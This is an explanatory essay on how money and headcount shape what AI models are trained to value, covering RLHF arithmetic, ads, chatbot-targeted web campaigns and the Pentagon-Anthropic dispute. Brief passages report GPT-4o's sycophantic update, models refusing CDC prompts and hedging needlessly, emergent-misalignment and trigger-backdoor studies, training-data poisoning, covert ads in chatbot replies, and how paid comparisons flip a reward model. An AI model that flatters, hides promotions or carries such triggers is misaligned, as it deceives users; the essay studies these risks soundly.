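# Money-weighted versus person-weighted influence over what AI systems are trained to value

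## What does it mean for money or people to carry weight in training?

Large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. A developer serves the same trained model to very large numbers of people, so a choice in training reaches all of them. Many of these choices involve values. They affect how frankly the model talks about a medical risk, how it treats a political question, which requests it refuses and how readily it flatters the person asking.

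People and organisations disagree about such choices, and they differ enormously in what they pay. Under money-weighted influence, a person's or group's effect on the model grows with what they pay or would pay. Under person-weighted influence, or equal voice, each person counts the same whatever they pay. Current training methods follow neither principle, for reasons that depend on which behaviour is in dispute and how a developer trains it into the model.

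### Default behaviour and settings

Default behaviour is what a deployed model does when no user, customer or instruction has changed its settings. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the company's intentions for its models, describes this as how Claude behaves "absent other instructions". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as starting points that others can override, and as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference.

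Several layers of settings sit on top of the trained model. Anthropic calls the companies and individuals who build products on Claude "operators". In one of Anthropic's examples, an airline can tell its customer-service version not to discuss the weather, presumably so that travellers don't mistake a remark about storms for advice on delays. Operators can widen or narrow what the model does for their users. They can also stop users from changing it, for instance by fixing the language of the replies. Users can make further changes where the operator allows it, and both must stay within Anthropic's limits.

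OpenAI ranks instructions in a similar way. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, had five levels of authority. The top two, root and system rules, came only from OpenAI, and no customer or user could override them. Developers (customers who build on OpenAI's models) ranked third and users fourth. Guidelines ranked last, and even a hint from the context could override them. For example, a request for a realistic pirate was enough to override the guideline against swearing. OpenAI replaced that text in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI sets firm limits only where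 it thinks people need protection.

A setting changes one conversation or one company's product. If one user asks for a pirate voice, other users never notice. A default applies to everyone who has not asked for something else, including people who do not know they can ask. The developer cannot give each person a different default without turning it into a setting, and cannot leave it blank either. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for code and says nothing more, so the model has to either explain the code or simply deliver it. OpenAI writes such answers down in advance because people find it harder to predict a model that works them out afresh each time.

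A firm that pays for a version of the model in its own house style changes only what it gets itself, but if its money changes the model's default behavior, it also changes what a schoolteacher on a free account gets. Some defaults are also harder to override than others. OpenAI wants the model to adapt its tone and format to the context, but to depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed, so influence over the default on objectivity will reach more conversations than influence over the default on tone.

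### Where values enter

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model learns to predict which words are likely to come next across a huge body of human writing. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the resulting model tends to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including harmful and biased ones. Nobody assigns weights to people at this stage, but a view that fills many pages will presumably influence the model more than one that fills few.

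The developer also writes down how it wants the model to behave. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. The revision dropped most of the detailed style guidance and kept some stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). For example, users can still ask for a one-sided case, but the model should not supply one because it guesses they want to hear it. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, and Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*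 that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish theirs.

These documents describe a target, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. It says training can lag behind a new version of the text or accidentally teach something inconsistent with it. It also says that no training process covers every situation, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. A group that gets its wording into the Spec has therefore changed what OpenAI trains towards, but may not have changed how the models behave by default.

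Preference data do much of the actual shaping. These are records of which of two model answers a person judged better. Coyne sets out the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps:

1. Annotators, whom the developer or a contractor pays to write, rate or compare answers, rank several possible outputs by some criterion such as harmfulness.
2. Where several annotators have judged the same output, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority.
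3. The developer fits a reward model to the results. This is a second model that can give a score to any answer, including answers no annotator ever saw.
4. The developer fine-tunes the language model, adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Some comparisons come from language models instead of people. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles. A language model then reads a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and its choice between the answers helps train the reward model in place of a human's choice. People still disagree, but now about the list, since someone has to decide who contributes to it and how.

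### Two weightings, and a developer who decides

Suppose a developer has several candidates for a default and wants to take account of everyone it affects. Let u_i(d) stand for how good default d is for person i, and w_i for the weight that person carries. The developer then chooses the d that maximises

Σ w_i · u_i(d) = w_1·u_1(d) + w_2·u_2(d) + … + w_n·u_n(d)

Person-weighted influence gives every w_i the same value. Money-weighted influence lets w_i rise with what person i pays.

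Some invented numbers for OpenAI's coding question show how weighting can change the result. Nine learners pay $20 a month each, and each gains 2 units if the model explains its code. One professional pays $200 a month and gains 10 units if the model gives only the code. With equal weights, the explanation wins by 18 to 10. With weights proportional to payment, the explanation scores 9 × 20 × 2 = 360 and the code alone scores 200 × 10 = 2,000. The result changes once the professional's weight exceeds 1.8 times a learner's, well below the 10 times that proportional weighting gives.

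Equal weighting can give a different result from majority rule because u_i reflects preference intensity (how much better one outcome is than another for a person) as well as direction. If the professional gained 20 units instead of 10, bare code would win by 20 to 18 with all weights equal. The sum becomes a head count, nine to one for the explanation, only if the developer records a 1 for the option each person prefers and a 0 for the other.

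Nobody can observe u_i directly. One possible measure is willingness to pay, the most money someone would give up to get one outcome instead of another. With that measure, money would affect the result through the u_i even if every w_i were equal. Often the developer will know only how people rank the options, and then equal weights may not determine the result. Conitzer and colleagues construct a case with 23 voters and three options in which three voting methods produce three different winners, although each method treats the voters alike. The Borda count, which awards points by rank, puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to their next choice, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which uses head-to-head majorities and discards the narrowest when they form a cycle, puts B first.

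A developer can also skip the sum and decide for itself, which comes closest to describing how the written rules are set today. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of staff have contributed text, and a group from across the company's departments approves the result. Public comments have led to many changes, but OpenAI chooses which ones to act on. In the web edition of *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, Anthropic calls the document the "final authority on our vision for Claude" and says that Amanda Askell wrote most of it. In the formula, the developer's own weight is one and everyone else's is zero, so other people's interests count only to the extent that the developer cares about them or finds it prudent to serve them. OpenAI lists protecting its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm among the goals of its Spec, alongside empowering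 users and preventing serious harm.

Hiring a thousand annotators need not change this. Coyne distinguishes different roles that annotators might have. In the role he calls extension, they answer as they think the designers would. The designers check their answers against "gold-standard" labels and can overrule any they dislike, since the aim is to apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. Annotators might instead provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they might hold real authority, like a small legislature whose decisions the developer has agreed to follow. Coyne thinks that authority requires a random or representative selection of the population, and probably the developer's consent as well. Only this last role resembles equal voice, but the data can look identical in all three cases because annotators can produce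 the same kind of list of comparisons in each.

### What preference training counts

The standard way to turn such a list into scores uses the Bradley–Terry rule. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the rule is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives A 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer finds the scores that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives the quantity to minimise as an unweighted sum with one term for each comparison, log(1 + exp(−(r_winner − r_loser))). The formula does not include who made the comparison, how many others that person made, or who paid. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the method treats annotators as interchangeable and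 their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. When the disagreements are real, fitting the scores amounts to making a collective decision by a rule that nobody openly chose.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 comparisons between two answers favour A and 300 favour B. With only two answers to score, the best fit makes the predicted share equal the observed share, so 0.70 = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), and the gap between their scores is ln(700/300) = 0.85 in A's favour. A sponsor who prefers B then adds 600 comparisons, all for B. This is sponsored feedback, meaning preference data that an outside party pays for and supplies for training a shared model. The totals are now 700 for A and 900 for B, and the gap becomes ln(700/900) = −0.25. The default flips to B, even though the first 1,000 judgments are unchanged and still in the data.

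The sponsor supplied 37.5% of the comparisons and overturned a 70% majority. In general, if a share p of N existing comparisons favours A, the sponsor needs more than N × (2p − 1) new ones to reverse the order. This threshold is 400 in the example, and would be 100 at a 55% majority and 40 at 52%, so a sponsor pays least to change the defaults on which people are most evenly divided.

Fine-tuning can enlarge a small gap in scores. The usual objective rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model, and a parameter, β, sets the balance between them. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(β × gap). If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 5, the trained model gives A about 69 times for every B before the sponsor arrives, and B about 3.5 times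 for every A afterwards.

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers first reduce the verdicts on each pair to a single majority label and discard the split. Under that procedure, a sponsor who adds 399 comparisons in the example doesn't change the label, but one who adds 401 decides it.

In real training, a reward model is one network that scores answers to all prompts, so the rest of the data may dilute the effect of paid comparisons on one subject, or the effect may spread to other subjects. The example shows the direction of the effect and the reason for it, but not its size in a commercial system.

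The number of answers can influence training, as well as the number of verdicts. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. Suppose the original 70–30 split now includes two clumsy paraphrases of B, which every annotator places just below B. A still beats each of its three rivals 70% of the time, for an average of 70%. B wins 30% against A but 100% against each paraphrase, for an average of 77%, so it now ranks first even though no one added a vote for B over A. Language models constantly generate such near-duplicates, and how many end up in the data depends more on sampling and filtering than on anyone's preferences.

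A Stanford course, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, treats weighting by volume as a choice about fairness and illustrates it with an AI assistant for academic reviewers. If the assistant learns from all past reviews, reviewers who wrote more of them have more influence. These reviewers tend to be senior native English speakers at prominent institutions. Because the assistant then helps them most, they use it more and generate still more data. In the course's simplified model, an initial advantage of 10% can grow to 40% after 15 rounds. That figure depends on the assumption that the quality of help rises more than proportionally with the amount of data, for which the course offers no measurements. The course proposes giving each reviewer equal weight instead, though this makes the estimates noisier.

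The same correction works for preference data, because a developer can multiply each comparison's term in the sum by a weight. Suppose the original 1,000 comparisons came from 1,000 people and the sponsor's 600 came from 20 contractors who made 30 each. Dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its author made leaves 700 for A and 320 for B, and the gap returns to A's favour, at 0.78. A developer who wanted payment to matter could instead count each of the sponsor's comparisons twice, which would move the gap to −0.76.

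Dividing by author fails if the sponsor pays 600 people to make one comparison each, because the totals are then 700 and 900 again and B wins. Equal voice in preference data therefore needs a rule about who may contribute as well as a weight for each contributor. For example, the developer could draw a random sample from the people who will live with the default.

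## How do customers, advertisers and governments already use money to influence models?

There is no public evidence that any developer sells influence over its model's defaults directly. Money reaches the models in other ways. Businesses pay for versions of their own. Advertisers pay for space beside the answers, and at least one government pays for web pages in the hope that chatbots will draw on them. Government agencies also buy enough AI services to bargain over the terms. (Annotation budgets, sponsored feedback and bounties are a separate channel, which the next section covers.)

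### Customers who buy their own version

A business that wants a model to write in its house style can pay for customer fine-tuning, in which the developer further trains a separate copy on the customer's own data and leaves the public default unchanged. The business uploads sample requests with the answers it wants, and the developer hosts the finished copy. When OpenAI opened this service for GPT-4o in August 2024, it promised not to use customers' data to train other models. It also kept some control by running automated safety tests on the copies and monitoring their use.

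Government agencies can obtain more thorough changes, as a lawsuit has revealed in unusual detail. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models reserved for national security customers, since March 2025. The commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept by contract. Claude Gov's safeguards are more limited. They record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and they cannot change the model's behaviour. The usage policy for military platforms is also looser and permits offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

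In 2025, Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. In effect, a large customer obtained an exception to the public default that a private user would have had little chance of getting.

Large customers also tend to keep their data out of shared training. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was not to train on data from its business plans, or from customers who connected their own software to its models, unless the customer opted in. It used data from personal accounts by default, including paid Plus and Pro accounts, unless users switched this off. Anthropic made a similar distinction in August 2025, when it began asking people on its free and paid personal plans whether it could train on their chats.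 The change did not apply to its commercial customers.

The main divide is therefore between businesses and individuals more than between paying and free users. In this respect, influence is the reverse of money-weighted, since the customers who spend most contribute least through their own conversations. They may still influence the model's defaults through their spending, because a developer that earns much of its revenue from programmers has good reason to train the shared model to suit them. This influence is plausible but hard to document, because the developer makes the choice itself and rarely publishes its commercial reasons.

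Pooled user feedback can quickly change how a model behaves by default. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later named a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as one probable cause. The change affected everyone who used the updated model, including people who had never rated an answer.

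### What narrow training can do to the rest of a model

Keeping customers' copies separate also limits a less obvious risk, that training on a narrow task can change behaviour far outside it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a coding request with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. They then asked the new model eight open-ended questions, which they had selected, on subjects unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to people or to their interests. Some proposed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions, and a copy fine-tuned on secure code almost never did.

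Two variations help to explain the result. In one, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was just as flawed, but the broad change did not appear, so the flaws alone cannot explain it. Deceiving the user seems to matter. In the other, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model was misaligned when the trigger was present and looked normal without it.

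Other researchers have since produced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and saw the effect even in very small models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI mixed correct and incorrect answers in varying proportions. Broad misalignment appeared once incorrect answers made up somewhere between a quarter and three-quarters of the data, depending on the subject. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

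If a developer pooled customers' fine-tuning data into the shared model, a customer who paid for a change on one subject might therefore change others, without either side intending it. A check limited to the customer's subject could miss these changes, and even a broader check could miss them if they depended on a trigger. But one customer's examples would be a tiny share of the pool, well below the proportions that Wang and colleagues needed. The experiments also used deceptive or plainly harmful data, so they give no reason to expect the same effect from a law firm's letters or a retailer's product descriptions. They support screening pooled data more than a prediction that pooling would corrupt the shared model's default behavior.

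### Advertising beside the answers

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for logged-in American adults on its Free tier and its low-cost Go tier. Subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans do not see them. OpenAI promises in *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026), the Danish edition of its announcement, that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. By May it had announced pilots in eight more countries.

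OpenAI chooses advertisements based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to advertisements. Someone looking for recipes might see an offer for a meal kit. It labels advertisements as sponsored and separates them from the answer. It keeps them away from health, mental health and politics, and gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. People on the Free tier can opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

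If OpenAI keeps its promise, advertisers buy only users' attention. A free user who asks for a recipe may see an ad for a meal kit, but will get the same recipe as a subscriber.

Outsiders could check part of this by sending the same questions many times from accounts with and without advertisements, and counting how often the advertisers' products appear in the answers. A consistent gap would be strong evidence that advertising affects answers as ChatGPT writes them. Finding no gap would not rule out an effect on training, because accounts on different tiers may share a trained model. If OpenAI rewarded that model for mentioning advertisers, subscribers' answers would shift too.

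To rule this out, an auditor would need to see what OpenAI rewards in training, and whether clicks, advertising revenue or material from advertisers play any part. An outsider without that access could compare successive models to see whether they mention companies more often once those companies start to advertise. That would be weaker evidence, since a company that advertises heavily may also be growing more popular.

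In March 2026 OpenAI reported that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed the advertisements. These figures may well be accurate, but they do not show whether advertising changed the model's answers, because a user can trust an answer that advertising has changed.

Researchers at the University of Michigan built a chatbot that worked personalised product promotions into its replies, and tested it on 179 people. Participants struggled to notice the promotions, and even preferred replies that contained hidden ones (Tang et al., *GenAI Advertising*, 2024). Many participants indicated that the chatbot had influenced them and their decisions (Tang and Shin, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, 2026). The promotions only slightly affected the chatbot's scores in standard performance tests, so a developer's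 usual quality checks might not reveal them.

The Michigan team later fine-tuned an open model to serve advertisements, so a developer could train a model to do this by default. These findings are not evidence that OpenAI does so, but they do mean that satisfied users and good test scores cannot confirm the company's promise.

### Web pages written for chatbots

Other payers try to influence answers without dealing with the developer, by publishing pages for chatbots to find. These pages could work in two ways.

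Early chatbots relied on what they had learned in training, so they were out of date on the news. Current ones often search the web and write an answer from some of the results. A page that turns up in the search can change that answer within minutes, but it does not alter the trained model, and its effect ends when the search stops finding it. The same page might also enter a later model's training data. It could then affect answers months afterwards, even with search turned off, and no citation would show where the view came from.

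Firms now sell "answer engine optimisation", a service that helps clients influence chatbots' answers through the web pages they search. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature, added questions and answers about himself to his campaign website. A chatbot that had recommended his opponent then recommended him. In a test by the research company Caucus AI, new text on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes.

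The largest documented campaign is Israel's. In September 2025 Brad Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, signed a contract to produce media for American audiences on Israel's behalf, through a German branch of the advertising group Havas. Parscale managed Donald Trump's 2020 presidential campaign. The terms are public because American law requires agents of foreign governments to file such contracts with the Justice Department.

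Responsible Statecraft reported that the contract was worth $6 million and set a target of 50 million impressions a month, with at least 80% of the content aimed at Gen Z. The contract called for websites and content to "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". It also listed "sentiment movement" among the people reached as a measure of the firm's performance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*.

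The reported sums vary because they cover different things. The Washington Examiner found that Israel initially paid $1.5 million a month, and that the most recent contract provided a lump sum of $6 million plus $3 million for advertising. Later reports give much larger totals. Ynetnews' *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that the money also paid for AI-generated text messages, conservative media and approaches to influencers. The totals therefore don't reliably show how much Israel spent on chatbots.

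Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* describes the method most fully. Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, helped to create nine websites. The team also built an imitation AI platform to test which pages it drew on, and found that it drew more on pages with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. The Washington Examiner counted 11 sites, all of which disclose that Clock Tower X runs them for Israel. Parscale defended the work as a transparent and lawful correction of false claims.

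Responsible Statecraft expected the sites to influence models through their training data. But Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that it is a misconception that anyone can persuade AI systems directly, and that his company makes information easier for them to retrieve when someone asks a question. The method fits his description, since the team tested which pages an AI platform would pick up, and only a developer could retrain a model.

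Evidence that it worked is patchy. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using its material, but would not release data. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using language from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner also failed to get ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Claude to cite the network.

A later test had a different result. Drop Site News asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered yes, and its top source was one of Clock Tower X's sites, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026), an unsigned article that Claude helped to draft. The site's footer disclosed the Israeli funding, but Perplexity's answer did not. This is stronger evidence that Perplexity cited the site than that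 the site changed the answer, because Perplexity might have answered yes from its other sources. Repeating the question with the site blocked could test this.

Israel's effort extended beyond Parscale's firm. The Hanover Institute, which Israel backs, published 124 reports in nine days on subjects such as the war in Gaza and antisemitism. It used technology meant to make chatbots cite them, according to Wullman's *124 reports in nine days* (2026). In Wullman's Hebrew account, *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים* (2026), officials concede that Israel has spent millions and that the results so far are far from impressive.

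A much smaller operation had more visible success in the 2026 US midterm elections. One person, Ben Torres Ezrick, a former chief marketing officer of the video platform Rumble, controls the Ballot Brief, a website of largely AI-generated election information. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to election questions and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied on established non-profit voter guides, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

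The site contained errors, and some of them spread. It credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the mistake. It also merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile.

The Ballot Brief probably cost far less than Israel's campaign, which suggests that money is not the main constraint. Competition from other pages may matter more. Thousands of news organisations have covered Gaza, but a chatbot searching for a little-known candidate's record may find only a handful of usable pages. Lloyd's experience in Missouri fits this explanation, which nobody has tested directly. If it is right, paid content will most affect answers about obscure subjects, where users are also least likely to spot a mistake.

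These tests counted citations, which show what a chatbot found in a search. To look for an effect on training, a researcher would have to turn search off and compare models trained before and after a campaign. Such an effect is possible in principle. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, made models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared by planting about 250 documents in their training data. Larger models did not need more documents. But nothing else in the data counteracted what the planted documents taught the models about the phrase. The effect of a pro-Israel website could be diluted by everything else that people have written about Israel, so the result does not apply to opinions on a heavily covered war.

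The developer also keeps some control over influence through search, because it decides how the model picks its sources. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude presents low-quality sources and works to reduce them. A campaign that has adapted to one set of source preferences can lose its advantage when the developer changes them.

### Conditions on federal purchases

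Governments can also bargain with developers openly, as customers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires language models bought by federal agencies to meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

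White House budget director Russell Vought turned the order into purchasing rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum usually known as M-26-04. Since December 2025, agencies have had to include terms on both principles in every new contract for a language model. They should also treat the terms as a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

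Vendors must supply at least a usage policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency can ask for more, including details of training steps that affect accuracy, the standing instructions given to the model, the results of political bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The rules do not bind national security systems, though he encourages agencies to apply them there. They expire after two years unless the budget office extends them.

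A vendor can comply without changing the default model it offers the public. The rules cover the model an agency buys, and Vought's list of relevant controls includes instructions a customer can add on top of a base model. A developer might still decide that one politically acceptable model is cheaper to maintain than two, in which case a federal contract would affect the answers everyone gets. There is no documentation of whether any developer has made that choice.

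Supporters of the rules can reasonably argue that a public body should buy accurate and non-partisan tools, and that disclosure makes a developer's choices easier to inspect. But agencies that answer to the president will decide what counts as ideological, and a vendor that fears losing its payments has a reason to avoid answers the current administration dislikes, whether or not they are accurate.

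### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the best-documented attempt by a large customer to change a developer's terms, the Pentagon sought fewer limits on how it could use Anthropic's model. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's policy for military users included bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those two bans.

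On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth formalised the designation in early March.

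The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a vendor should not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the risk assessment, argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. Thayer (2026) made a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argued that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty that a court should take seriously.

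Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier. The company also submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was deployed.

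That evidence shows that a model's permitted uses can change without a change in its trained values. The two prohibitions were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. If it had given way, its lawyers would have deleted two clauses from a policy that applied only to defence work, and people using the public Claude would have noticed no difference.

The dispute extended to training because Anthropic has to train a new model to replace an old one, and Michael feared hidden biases in what it supplied. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before use, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. On her reasoning, the Pentagon may buy from another vendor,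 but the government may not use its legal powers to punish a supplier for its views.

A federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld Anthropic's exclusion under a parallel designation by two votes to one on 25 September, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. That designation rests on a 2018 law covering attempts to "manipulate" a product, whereas the law before Lin concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, considers that reading far too broad.

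The appeals court also treated training as a form of control over the customer. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law addressed deceptive subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

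On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and Lin's ruling against the other designation remains in effect.

By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its switch away from Anthropic and was installing OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini on classified networks, MeriTalk reported. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described early deployments of "military-tuned" models, which again suggests that the military uses different versions from the public.

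Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Other developers can see these potential losses, so the Pentagon may have made them less willing to propose any restrictions, even though it did not get Anthropic to drop its last two.

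## Whose judgments does paid annotation carry?

When a developer pays annotators to compare a model's answers, the annotators supply the judgments, but the developer largely controls what those judgments will be. It writes the instructions, decides who is suitable, checks the work and can drop annotators who disagree with it. An annotator's own opinion can influence the model only where these controls allow it.

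### Whom OpenAI aligned InstructGPT to

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper gives an unusually frank account of this arrangement. Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", it names the annotators, the researchers and OpenAI's customers.

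OpenAI found the annotators, about 40 contractors, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. The annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The annotators' own views did not decide this trade-off in either case.

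The researchers also told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

Customers influenced which requests the model learned to handle. They wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model (26,584 of 33,207), and annotators wrote the rest. In the last stage of training, every prompt came from a customer. OpenAI kept at most about 200 prompts from any one organisation, so the heaviest users could not dominate the data. This cap made organisations' influence more equal, but only among those that already had access. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted users from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees.

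Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these customers did not represent everyone affected by language models. A customer's interests can also conflict with those of its users, for example if it wants them to spend as long as possible on its platform.

### One judgment on its way to the reward model

In a hypothetical case, an annotator compares two answers to a patient's question about an operation. One states the death rate plainly, and the other is gentler and leaves it out. The annotator prefers the plain one.

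InstructGPT's evaluation instructions counted psychological harm as harm, so an annotator might have felt bound to choose the gentler answer. For borderline cases, however, the instructions suggested that annotators ask which answer they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help. The annotators' own views count in those cases because OpenAI asked for them.

Screening may exclude applicants whose views differ from those of a company's researchers. OpenAI compared applicants' rankings with its researchers' rankings and used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. Suppose a screening test has 20 comparisons, eight of which depend on frankness about risk. An applicant who prefers frank answers where the researchers prefer gentle ones, but agrees with them on everything else, scores 60% and probably fails. If only four comparisons depend on frankness, the same applicant scores 80%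 and passes. If 60 of 100 applicants share this preference, the first test can remove that majority before anyone records a comparison for training.

Not all developers screen this way. Coyne contrasts InstructGPT with Anthropic, which in the same year let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit. Anthropic chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few for very poor work. But it also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which may have brought their judgments closer to its own.

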